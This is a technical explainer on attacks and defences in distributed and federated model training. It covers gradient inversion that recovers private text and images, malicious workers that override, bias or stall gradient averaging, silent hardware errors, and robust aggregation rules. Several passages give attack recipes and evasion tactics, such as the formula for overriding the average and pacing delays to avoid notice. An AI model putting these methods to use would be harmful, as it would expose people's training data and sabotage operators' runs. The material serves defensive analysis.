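Text is harder to recover than images, which can tolerate slightly wrong pixels. It consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so even a small error produces a different word. *TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. It changes the measure of distance so that a few large gradient entries don't dominate it, and gives more weight to layers near the input. The attack recovered up to 88.9% of tokens in a collection of sentences mostly 5 to 15 words long.

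*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) points out that the attacker must know the model's architecture and current weights. A federated server has both, and so does an eavesdropper who has copied the model. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) notes that LAMP, a well-known text attack, also needed the exact length of every sequence and needed the client to switch off dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training. The attacker doesn't need the exact batch size, however. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, found that moderately overestimating it generally works as well as knowing it, or better.

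### Images from modern networks

For images, matching gradients looks much less dangerous on current networks than it did in 2019. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested it on several modern image classifiers and three object detectors. They concluded that reconstruction is improbable in modern, performance-optimised configurations, even from a batch of one image. The failure is more convincing because they strengthened the attack and gave the attacker the correct labels. One detector, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable, but only when clients trained it in the mode meant for making predictions.

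The conclusion does not cover attackers who have prior knowledge of what the images look like. They can take a generative model trained on public pictures and search only among the images it can produce. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes this approach for vision transformers. The search adjusts the generator's short input code instead of every pixel, which leaves far fewer unknowns. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be considerably stronger, and cite one that reconstructed images of 224 × 224 pixels from vision transformers. But a generator trained on holiday photographs may be little help with X-rays. Some of the evidence also comes from easy tests. *GUIDE* (2025) criticises an earlier attack for using one image at a time, which is unrealistic for federated learning.

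These uncertainties have already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The country's privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. The model used tables of patient data, so reassuring results about images don't show that it was safe. Tables often go straight into a fully connected layer, whose inputs division can recover. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered every example in batches of 64 from a table of smartphone sensor readings, and 47.5% in batches of 128.

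### Text from language models

The strongest recent text attacks use the gradient to rule out words that could not have been in the batch. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and multiplies these vectors by weight matrices. Each column of a weight matrix's gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors in the batch. If there were two tokens and each vector had three numbers, all the columns would lie in one plane, and a word whose vector pointed out of that plane could not have been in the batch. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, so the columns for a batch of 128 tokens cover only a small part of the space, which rules out nearly every wrong word.

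An attack called DAGER tests candidate tokens this way, one by one. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no test with a gradual search that moves a guessed vector towards the allowed space in 15 layers at once. They attacked Gemma-3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights, using passages of 16 tokens. The ROUGE-1 score, which measures the overlap between recovered and original tokens regardless of order, was 98.8% with one passage in the batch and 92.2% with eight. The server only had to read the gradient, without altering the model.

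*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) targets larger batches and longer texts. The attack narrows down the likely tokens, assembles them into candidate sentences, then picks the few sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. Li and Li tested it on models of up to 8 billion weights and still recovered meaningful text, though not whole batches, when the gradient was averaged over 128 examples.

Kalikman and colleagues note that once the number of tokens approaches the length of each vector, the allowed space fills up and their method can no longer exclude anything. Covenant-72B, for example, has vectors of 8,192 numbers, and a worker in a large pretraining run can easily process more tokens than that in one step. Fine-tuning on small batches of short private messages is much more exposed.

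### When the server tampers with the model

A dishonest server can send clients a model altered so that its gradients reveal more of the training data. Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that such attacks cannot be both effective and hard to detect in realistic federated learning. Some attacks insert an extra fully connected layer at the front, but standard software raises an error or ignores a layer that the client's own model lacks. Others make convolutional filters copy the input unchanged, which a client can detect by inspecting the filters.

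The stealthiest attack they examine, SEER, trains the doctored weights together with a secret decoder, so that the weights look natural. It extracts one image from batches of up to 512, with a success rate above 90%. Wang and Li trace this to batch normalization, a technique that rescales each image's values using the average of the whole batch. It allows the server to target the darkest image in the batch, for instance, and there is almost always exactly one. Without it, the server has to choose a range of brightness in advance and hope that one image falls inside. With M images and M equally likely ranges, the chance of that is

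(1 − 1/M)^(M−1)

which falls towards 37% as M grows. Most transformers use other kinds of normalization. A chance of 37% would still be a serious leak, so the argument depends more on two other points: several local training steps overwrite the doctored weights, and clients can check the model before using it. Wang and Li's check runs five trial steps on 128 examples and takes under a second. It gave scores below 4,000 throughout an honest training run, against nearly 100 billion for a model doctored by one known attack.

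The server may not need to tamper with the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered more from an unmodified network than earlier single-round attacks had from a modified one, and neither *TIGER* nor *SOMP* involves tampering. A client that inspects the model would find nothing wrong. The objection about local steps is stronger, since Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have not yet extended their attack to clients that take several steps before replying.

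### Four ways to send less

Engineers compress gradients mainly to save bandwidth. The table shows four methods applied to the 140 GB gradient of a model with 70 billion weights. The figures are calculated from typical settings, not measured.

| Method | Average data per step | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No compression, 2 bytes per number | 140 GB | None |
| Largest 1% of entries, 6 bytes each including the position | 4.2 GB | 33-fold |
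| Signs only, 1 bit per number | 8.75 GB | 16-fold |
| Rank-4 approximation of matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 | 0.14 GB | 1,024-fold |
| One exchange every 30 steps | 4.7 GB | 30-fold |

Each worker can send only the largest entries of its gradient, with their positions. It usually keeps the rest and adds them to its next gradient, so much of the withheld information is sent later. Zhu and colleagues called this kind of pruning the most effective defence that leaves the training settings unchanged, but they were judging it against their own attack from 2019. The entries that are sent are still exact. In the example with input (2, 3), keeping the two largest of the three gradient entries removes the bias gradient but still reveals the ratio of the inputs.

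Rounding each gradient value from 32 bits to 16 halves the traffic. Kalikman and colleagues tested how this affects inversion with four passages per batch. DAGER's score dropped to zero because its strict test fails on rounded values, but their own attack's score fell only from 99.1% to 94.5%. Testing against DAGER alone would therefore have made the defence look effective. Sending only the sign of each value discards far more information, though workers can still combine the signs by majority vote. In the example, all three signs are positive, which reveals that both inputs were positive but not how large they were.

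Low-rank approximation replaces a large gradient matrix with the product of two thin ones. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has about 67 million entries, while two 8,192 × 4 matrices have 65,536 in total. When a batch contains many tokens, the approximation should distort the space that text attacks rely on. With small batches, it may hide nothing. The gradient of a fully connected layer is a sum of one rank-1 matrix per example, so for four images or fewer, an ideal rank-4 approximation reproduces it exactly.

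With low-rank adapters, a client trains small matrices while the rest of the model stays fixed, and sends only the gradients of those matrices. *MineGrad* (2026) reports recovering text from such gradients, including a user's remark about eating "approx 1200 cals per day", and recovering some tokens from an aggregate of 100 samples. Kalikman and colleagues class *MineGrad* as an attack in which the server tampers with the model.

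Synchronising less often makes both division and guessing much harder. A worker that takes 30 steps alone sends the combined effect of 30 batches, and the attacker never sees the weights in between. Wang and Li report that as few as five rounds of ordinary training significantly weakened SEER. But *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* cites an attack that could still extract labels after several local steps, and Valadi and colleagues mention published reconstructions from updates that covered several passes through a client's data.

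Covenant-72B combined several of these methods, so each participant sent less than 70 megabytes per step on average.

### Why compression carries no guarantee

Even a heavily compressed gradient can hold far more information than the training examples contain. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 262,000 takes 18 bits, so a batch of 100,000 tokens needs at most 1.8 million bits, or 225 kilobytes. Covenant-72B's participants sent updates of 2 GB, nearly 9,000 times as large. This doesn't prove that an attacker can recover the text, but it means that compressing a gradient doesn't necessarily protect the text.

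Compression also usually follows a predictable rule. An attacker who knows the rule can compress the gradient of each guess at the training data and compare it with the compressed gradient that was shared. Compression removes the information that matters least for training, which may not be the information that matters most for privacy. So even if one attack fails against compressed gradients, another might succeed. Kalikman and colleagues list compression among the defences they have yet to test against their own method.

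### Clipping and adding noise

Differential privacy replaces "no known attack works" with a mathematical limit. Training with it changes how a worker combines the gradients of individual examples:

1. Calculate each example's gradient separately.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C.
3. Add up the gradients and add random noise with standard deviation σ·C to every number.
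4. Divide by the number of examples and update the model as usual.

With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. No example can move the sum by more than 1, however unusual it is, and the noise hides movements of that size. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible results:

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

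The number ε measures the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Leaving δ aside, one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee. Every training step weakens the guarantee further, so longer runs need more noise for the same ε.

The noise is a bigger problem for larger models because it is added to every number in the gradient. With σ and C both at 1, the noise across 70 billion weights has a total length of about √(70 billion), or 265,000. Each clipped gradient has a length of at most 1, so the noise is larger than the sum of the gradients unless the batch exceeds 265,000 examples. Training can still work with smaller batches than that, because the noise points in a new direction at each step and partly cancels out over many steps. Even so, private training works better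 with very large batches, which take more computation. Training only a small adapter reduces the noise, to a length of 10,000 for 100 million weights. Clipping also takes extra memory or time, because the worker has to handle each example separately instead of computing only the batch's total gradient.

Kalikman and colleagues measured how noise affects both accuracy and inversion. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy barely changed until the noise in each gradient entry exceeded a standard deviation of 0.01. At 1, the model was close to guessing. They then ran their attack with less noise than that, again on passages of 16 tokens:

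| Passages in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.00001 | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 97.4% | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 89.8% | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 92.9% | 42.2% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 83.9% | 27.8% | 19.4% |

Noise too weak to harm accuracy left most of a single passage readable, but it protected batches of eight much better. The experiment added noise without clipping, so it didn't provide the formal guarantee. It also tested noise only up to 0.001, although accuracy held steady up to about 0.01. Noise between those levels might stop the attack with little loss of accuracy.

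The protection also depends on who adds the noise. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues explain in *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning* that in central differential privacy, the server adds it, which protects against people who later examine the model but assumes that the server is trustworthy. A dishonest server would still see the raw gradients and could invert them. If each participant adds noise before sending, the server never sees a clean gradient, but the noise adds up. If 100 participants each add as much noise as the server would have, the average is ten times as noisy.

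Adding noise to the gradients does not keep the model confidential, because an eavesdropper can apply the same noisy gradients to their own copy of the model. If the averaged gradient for a weight is 0.2 and the noise adds 0.05, the workers and the eavesdropper all apply 0.25.

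## How much can one bad worker slow a training run?

One bad worker can stop a training run if the others wait for it indefinitely or average in whatever it sends. Operators usually remove a worker that does this openly, so the damage depends largely on how long the worker goes unnoticed. A slightly slow worker delays every other machine by the same amount. A worker that sends slightly wrong gradients does little harm as one of a thousand, but much more if it has accomplices. Faulty chips can do similar damage by accident, and finding the faulty chip can take more computing than the training run.

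### Useful progress per hour

A bad worker can make steps take longer, make each step less useful, or force the run to throw away steps it has already taken. One expression covers all three:

useful progress per hour = (3,600 / t) · p · k

Here t is the time per step in seconds, and p is the average progress per step relative to a clean run. If a run needs 10% more steps to reach the same loss, p is about 0.91. k is the share of running time that contributes to the final model. The rest goes to downtime and to steps lost in a crash or a rollback to an earlier checkpoint.

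Suppose a clean run takes 5 seconds per step, or 720 steps per hour. A bad worker stretches each step to 6 seconds, or 600 steps per hour, reduces the progress per step to 0.9 of a clean step's, and causes enough crashes to waste 5% of the time. The run then makes 600 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 513 clean steps' worth of progress per hour, which is 71% of the original. Someone watching only the throughput would see just the drop from 720 to 600. If the progress per step falls to zero or below, the run makes no progress, however fast the steps are.

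### Waiting for the slowest worker

When all workers must exchange gradients before continuing, a step lasts as long as its slowest worker:

t = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) + any communication that computation does not hide

With many workers, rare delays become common. If each of 1,000 workers is independently slow in 0.1% of steps, the chance that at least one is slow in a given step is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

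About 63% of steps therefore take longer, although each worker is slow only once in a thousand steps. If a slow step takes twice the normal time, the whole run takes about 63% longer. This assumes the delays are independent. If one worker caused all the delays, it would slow every step. Only 0.1% of steps would be slow if all the workers paused at the same time.

Real delays seem to be closer to the persistent kind. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,079 language-model training jobs run at ByteDance between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. Using the start and end times of the main operations in a sample of each job's steps, they simulated the job as if every operation of the same type had taken the same time, then compared the result with the actual timeline. Stragglers made 42.5% of the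 jobs at least 10% slower. They wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours overall and at least 45% in the worst 1% of jobs. Within an affected job, most steps were slow by a similar amount.

Faulty workers explained more than half of the slowdown in only 1.7% of the affected jobs. More often, the cause was unevenly divided work, as when the last pipeline stage had more to compute than the others. But while jobs took 1.28 times as long as they should have on average, those slowed by faulty workers took 3.04 times as long, which wasted two-thirds of their GPU time.

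ByteDance's cluster had ample network capacity and regular health checks, so other clusters may fare worse. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study in which slow hardware affected 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by an average of 35%.

In *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs*, Zhang and Shen (2025) limited one worker's CPU to 20% of capacity while training a small image model. Early in training, the model's accuracy rose by 0.48% in two minutes, compared with 1.52% without the slow worker. With the slow worker still present, letting each worker update the model without waiting for the others raised the gain to 1.04%. But when no worker was slow, this asynchronous method took longer than the synchronous one to reach the target accuracy, because some gradients were out of date when they arrived.

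### Using the waiting time

StragglAR, a method from Devraj, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating ALLREDUCE with a Persistent Straggler*, keeps the straggler's gradient but gives the other workers something to do while they wait. They run a reduce-scatter among themselves, so that each holds the sum of one chunk from everyone except the straggler. When the straggler arrives, it pairs with each of them in turn to complete the chunks, while the others pass on those already finished. When n is a power of two, the time spent after the straggler's arrival is proportional to

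(n + log₂ n − 2)/(n − 1) · G

where G is again the size of the gradient. For a ring it is 2 · (n − 1)/n · G. With eight GPUs, the figures are 1.29·G and 1.75·G, which would make the exchange 36% faster in theory. Devraj and colleagues measured a speedup of 22% on an eight-GPU server. For very large groups, the theoretical speedup approaches a factor of two. This does not break the lower bound on all-reduce traffic, because part of the exchange takes place before the straggler is ready.

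The 22% applies only to the all-reduce, not the whole training step, and the workers must still wait for the straggler to finish computing. The method also needs fast links between every pair of GPUs, and the straggler must always be the same known machine. That last condition can be met in practice. Devraj and colleagues found stragglers in all nine of their fine-tuning runs, and in one group the same GPU was slowest in 98% of steps.

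### What a deliberate attacker could add

These studies describe faults, poor planning and, in Zhang and Shen's case, a steady limit on one worker's CPU. An attacker can choose when to be slow. For instance, it could delay only the last bucket of gradients in each step, when no backward computation remains to hide the delay. Two dishonest workers could take turns being slow, which would defeat StragglAR because it computes its schedule in advance for one particular GPU.

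A patient attacker would keep the delay just below the level that prompts an investigation. If one of 1,000 GPUs makes every step 10% longer, the run wastes about 91 GPU-hours every hour. Such a worker might go unnoticed for a long time in a cluster with little monitoring. Lablup reports that its operators did not measure the speed of individual steps and noticed slow machines only by comparing whole sessions. *Guard* (2026) reports that monitoring machines during training and testing them offline improved step efficiency by up to 70% and cut the variation between runs from 20% to 1%.

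Operators can also set a deadline and continue without late workers. This limits t, but an attacker who can delay honest workers' messages could then make the run discard their gradients, which lowers p instead.

### Sending a gradient that overrides the rest

Plain averaging gives one worker complete control if it knows what the others have sent. To make the average equal any target a, the worker sends

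n · a − (the sum of the other workers' gradients)

Suppose three honest workers have gradients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for some weight, and an attacker who controls a fourth wants the average to be −1. The honest gradients sum to 0.6, so the attacker sends −4.6, which makes the total −4 and the average −1.

In a ring all-reduce, each worker is the last to add its part to one of the chunks, so it sees the exact sum of the other workers' parts before adding its own. It has to guess the sums for the other chunks, but an attacker who only wants to ruin the model needs little precision. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) points out that a single worker can push the weights arbitrarily far from a good solution by sending a large enough update.

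Many training runs scale down the average gradient when it is unusually large. This stops the weights from jumping to absurd values, but it doesn't remove the attack. If one worker's gradient is a million times as large as the rest, the scaled-down average still points almost exactly in the direction that worker chose.

Such a crude attack is easy to spot. If the average gradient is suddenly a thousand times its usual length, an operator who can see the individual gradients will soon find the worker responsible.

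### Hiding inside normal variation

Honest workers disagree because they compute gradients on different examples. An attacker can exploit this by sending a value that is wrong but no more unusual than many honest ones. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, give the formula for the best-known version, called A Little Is Enough:

v = m + z · s

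For each weight, m is the average of the honest gradients, s is their standard deviation, and z sets the size and direction of the shift. Bolatov and colleagues use z = 1. Suppose the honest average is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the attackers shift downwards, so z is −1 and they send 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If honest values follow a bell curve, about one in six is lower than that, so the value does not stand out. With eight honest workers and two attackers, the average falls from 0.2 to 0.14.

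The attack does more damage to weights on which the honest workers barely agree. If the honest average is 0.02 with the same spread, the attackers send −0.28 and the overall average becomes −0.04, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. Honest errors largely cancel out over many steps because their direction varies, but the attackers can push the same way every time.

A single attacker limited to such shifts has little effect in a large group. One attacker among 1,000 workers would lower the average in the first example from 0.2 to 0.1997. The effect of subtle sabotage therefore depends on the share of workers the attacker controls, which is why Sybil attacks matter so much in open runs. Baruch and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2019, reported that corrupting 20% of the workers degraded an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. Malinovsky and colleagues report that attacks of this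 kind get past many widely used defences.

### Turning the average against the descent direction

A bad worker can also target the direction of the whole gradient. A small step reduces the loss if the average that the workers apply has a positive inner product with the true gradient, which means that multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results gives a positive number. If the inner product is negative, the two point in broadly opposite directions and the step increases the loss.

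Suppose b of the n workers are dishonest and each sends the honest average multiplied by −c. The overall average is then

(n − b − b·c)/n times the honest average

With two attackers among ten workers and c = 1, the update keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its length. Above c = 4, it reverses. A lone attacker among 1,000 workers would need c to exceed 999 to reverse the update, which would be conspicuous. AdamW divides each update by the gradient's recent size, so it largely undoes a constant shrinkage but not a reversal.

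Xie and colleagues published the method in 2020 as inner-product manipulation and used it to break two averaging rules that other researchers had designed to tolerate bad workers. When honest gradients are widely scattered, a short vector pointing the wrong way can look more typical than most of them, so a rule that favours typical values may select it. In one delayed attack that Bolatov and colleagues test, the dishonest workers behave honestly for 50 steps, then start sending the honest average multiplied by −2.

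### Tests on language models

Much of the early evidence came from small image classifiers, and the recent tests on language models are still small. In *SENTINEL* (2026), a language model with 0.6 billion weights was trained in a pipeline where a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. When the malicious workers sent random gradients, the model's final loss was 9.595 without any checks and 3.818 with checks that caught the attackers after one step on average. A loss of 9.595 is a perplexity of about 14,700, which means the unprotected model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between that many equally likely tokens. The protected model's perplexity was about 45.

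Random gradients are a crude attack, however. Malinovsky and colleagues tested four attacks on a language model of 38 million weights, which they trained on simple stories with an averaging rule that resists outliers. Under attack, an optimizer called Muon gave lower perplexity than the versions of plain gradient descent they tested. Bolatov and colleagues used such rules to train a small model that predicts text one character at a time, and training held up better when they also set a fixed limit on the length of each update. The choice of optimizer thus affects how much harm bad workers can do. But these runs were all defended, so they can't be used to estimate how much subtle attacks would slow the training of a large language model with plain averaging.

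### Losing work to crashes

A worker that crashes usually stops the whole job, which then restarts from its last checkpoint. The campaign that Lablup analysed had 23 abnormal stops in about 1,294 hours of training, or one every 56 hours. Each stop wiped out an average of 0.98 hours of work, and sessions took an average of 33 minutes to load at the start. Over the 23 stops, the lost work and loading time add up to about 35 hours, or 2.7% of the total.

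Saving checkpoints more often reduces the loss but takes time as well. If saving takes δ and failures come an average of M apart, the standard estimate of the best interval is

√(2 · δ · M)

With a checkpoint save time (δ) of 18 seconds and a mean time between failures (M) of 56.2 hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about 45 minutes. The actual interval was 133.5 minutes for most of the campaign. Lablup estimates that saving and lost work together took up 2.2% of the time. The same formula gives about 1.3% at the best interval.

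The estimate assumes that failures occur at random, so each one destroys about half an interval's work. A saboteur could do much more damage by crashing the job just before every checkpoint, which would bring k down to zero. The operators would soon notice the pattern and could exclude the worker. But a worker that did this only once a day would look like an unreliable machine, and each crash would set a run with 133.5-minute intervals back by more than two hours, plus the restart time.

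### Errors that raise no alarm

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip computes wrong numbers without reporting a fault. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss. Their detection system slowed training by 0.86%.

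At that rate, a run on 16,000 GPUs would have an incident about every five days. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta figures that imply one about every eight days at the same scale, and a Google report of one every week or two. The real rates may be higher, since nobody can count undetected errors.

A single wrong bit can have the same effect as the crude attack on averaging. Many runs store each gradient value in a 16-bit format with eight bits for the exponent, which sets the value's scale. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 can multiply the value by a huge factor. One such flip turns a gradient of 0.001 into 0.256, and flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 3 × 10³⁵.

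The errors that cause the largest jump in the loss are not always the most harmful. When Xia and colleagues injected errors into two small language models during training, errors in many parts of the network produced a spike in the loss that later faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier token, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. A saboteur could corrupt those calculations. Xia and colleagues then tested a protection method on two other models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, where it increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

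By the time a silent error is detected, the latest checkpoints may already contain its effects, so the run has to go back further than after a crash. Zheng and colleagues used ByteDance's records to estimate the lost computing. The table shows it as a share of the computing in a full training run, broken down by how often repeating the same work reproduces the error.

| Error appears in | Retraining | Finding the chip |
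|---|---|---|
| Every replay | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 1% of replays | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% of replays | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% of replays | 1.51% | 290% |

They call these estimates optimistic. For the rarest errors, finding the faulty chip by the usual method of repeating the work would take almost three times as much computing as the training run. Their system narrows the search by giving two halves of the cluster identical data and comparing the results, which must match bit for bit if the hardware is healthy. It has handled 40 incidents, and training can usually resume within an hour of isolating the faulty group.

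### Why sabotage and faulty hardware look alike

A saboteur and a faulty chip both appear as a legitimate worker that sometimes sends wrong numbers, and faulty chips are erratic enough that sabotage could pass for a hardware fault. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and only one run went wrong. In another test on the same GPU, one multiplication sometimes gave a large result with the wrong sign, which resembles an attack that reverses gradients. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from the same checkpoint, six of which had a spike in the loss, at different steps. In their experience, standard hardware tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, and the chips' own error counters look normal. Engineers have spent weeks looking for software bugs in such cases.

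Repeating a calculation on a healthy machine can prove that a result was wrong, but not why. A fault that returns on the same chip suggests a hardware problem, and Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident they detected on the GPUs involved. But a fault could take days to recur, and one faulty GPU passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later. A saboteur could likewise behave well whenever someone repeats the work. Errors that consistently push the model in one harmful direction would be more suspicious, because hardware faults aren't designed to cause a particular harm.

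In either case, the immediate remedy is to remove the machine and return to a clean checkpoint. That normally ends the problem if the cause is a faulty chip, but a saboteur may control other workers or rejoin under another name. Saboteurs can also switch off or falsify any check that runs on their own machines. Lei and colleagues' detector works because ByteDance controls the software on every worker, and the organizers of an open run don't have that control.

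## What do averaging rules that resist sabotage cost?

Averaging rules that resist sabotage require extra computing and waste some of the honest workers' computation. The median and the trimmed mean need little extra computing, while Krum compares every pair of gradients and may discard all but one. All of these rules need each worker's gradient separately, which a ring all-reduce does not provide. None removes a bad worker's influence entirely, and they do worse when honest workers have different kinds of data. Repeating each computation on several workers avoids the last problem but multiplies the computing by the number of copies.

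### Four rules

Suppose five workers send gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −50 for the same weight. The values from the four honest workers average 1.0, but the mean of all five is −9.2.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight, which is 1.0 here. The trimmed mean drops a few of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of about 0.97, which is slightly off because an honest worker's 1.1 was dropped along with the −50. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, tested both rules on handwritten digits with 40 workers, 5% of which trained on wrong labels. The wrong labels cut the accuracy of plain averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

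Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, picks the whole gradient of the worker with the lowest score. If the operator expects at most b bad workers among n, each gradient's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours. In the example, with b = 1, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The two values of 1.0 each score 0.01, the 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the −50 scores about 5,192, so Krum picks 1.0.

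Krum counts only the nearest neighbours because two attackers could otherwise defeat it by working together. Suppose the four honest workers face attackers sending −104 and −20. The mean of all six values is −20, so a rule that picked the value closest to all the others would choose the second attacker's value.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes a weakness of Krum in large models. Krum compares gradients by distance, which can be the same whether two gradients differ slightly in every entry or hugely in one. If honest gradients of a million entries each differ from their average by 0.001 per entry, their distance from it is 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. An attacker can match the average everywhere except in one entry and shift that entry by 1, which is 1,000 times the usual variation, without being farther from the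 average than the honest gradients are.

Their remedy, Bulyan, uses Krum to pick n − 2b gradients one at a time. For each weight, it then averages the n − 4b picked values closest to their median. With seven workers and one attacker, it picks five gradients and averages three values per weight. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) presents Multi-Bulyan, which reduces the noise further. Each time it picks a gradient, it also averages the lowest-scoring gradients (a rule called multi-Krum). The final step combines those averages instead of single gradients.

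### How many bad workers each rule tolerates

The table assumes 100 workers. The last column shows how many gradients' worth of precision remains when the operator has prepared for ten bad workers but nobody attacks.

| Rule | Most bad workers tolerated | Work per weight grows with | Useful gradients out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | n | 100 |
| Median | 49 | n | About 64 |
| Trimmed mean | 49, if it trims that many from each end | n | About 94 |
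| Krum | 48 | n² | 1 at worst |
| Multi-Krum | 48 | n² | 88 |
| Multi-Bulyan | 24 | n² | 78 |

The figures for the median and trimmed mean come from standard statistics and assume normally distributed noise. Those for the Krum family follow from El-Mhamdi and colleagues' theorems.

The limits depend on assumptions about the honest workers. Yin and colleagues assume that all workers draw their data from the same source. Their proof for the trimmed mean also requires that extreme values be very rare. Their proof for the median requires that gradients not be too lopsided and, in practice, that there be more workers than the model has weights. Neural networks don't meet that last condition, so the evidence that the median works for them comes from experiments. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean needs an estimate of the number of attackers, because it must drop at least that many values from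 each end.

Krum's proof requires the true gradient to be much longer than the noise in each worker's estimate, about 9.5 times as long with 20 workers and four attackers. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured this ratio for an image model trained in batches of 128 in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*. After about 40 passes through the data, no entry of the gradient was more than 1.15 times its noise. Noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so the batches would have to be nearly 70 times as large for Krum's guarantee to apply. Krum may still work without the guarantee, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that attackers can get past this family of rules once the model has nearly converged. They argue that this does little harm because engineers normally stop training around then.

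These rules can produce a poor model even when the number of malicious workers is within their limits. Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock, in *dSTAR*, simulated 25 workers training an image classifier, 35% of them malicious, which is fewer than the trimmed mean or Krum should tolerate. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 94.3% accuracy. Under A Little Is Enough, the attack that hides within normal variation, the trimmed mean reached 11.9% and Krum 10.0%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Under inner-product manipulation, the trimmed mean reached 20.5% and Krum 76.3%.

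Some error is unavoidable. Researchers describe a rule's quality with a number κ, defined by

(distance from the rule's output to the honest average)² ≤ κ · (average squared distance of the honest gradients from their own average)

A perfect rule would have κ = 0, but *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) cites a proof that κ cannot be below b/(n − 2b). With 100 workers, this minimum is 0.125 for ten attackers, 0.5 for 25 and 2 for 40. The guarantee becomes weak well before attackers make up half of the workers.

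Yin and colleagues express the unavoidable error in terms of data. If each of n workers has N examples and a share α of the workers is bad, no method can get the error below roughly

α/√N + 1/√(n·N)

With 100 workers holding 10,000 examples each, the error from limited data is 0.001. If ten of those workers are bad, they add another 0.001, which doubles the error. Adding more workers would reduce only the error from limited data if a tenth of them were still bad.

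### Computing, memory and waiting

With 1,000 workers, averaging takes about 1,000 additions per weight. Krum compares 499,500 pairs of gradients, and each comparison takes three operations per weight, so it needs about 1.5 million operations per weight. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per weight for each token. If each worker processes 10,000 tokens per step, Krum needs as much arithmetic as 25 workers do in the whole step. This adds only 2.5% to each worker's arithmetic if all the workers share it equally, but it is far too much for one server.

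With few workers, rules based on distances between gradients can be faster than the median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues timed the rules on one GPU with gradients of ten million entries. Multi-Krum was faster than PyTorch's median with up to 17 workers, and multi-Bulyan with up to 15, because GPUs compute distances very efficiently.

Memory is a problem for all of these rules. A server that averages can add each gradient to a running total and then discard it, so it needs 140 GB for a model with 70 billion weights. To compare 100 gradients, the server has to hold them all at once, which takes 14 TB.

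Splitting the weights among several servers helps. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) points out that each server can then compute the medians for its own weights without contacting the others, whereas Krum's servers have to combine their distances. This adds little traffic, about 2 megabytes for 1,000 workers if each distance takes 4 bytes. The delay matters more, because Krum can't choose a gradient until the last part of every gradient has arrived, while the median can be computed bucket by bucket during the backward pass.

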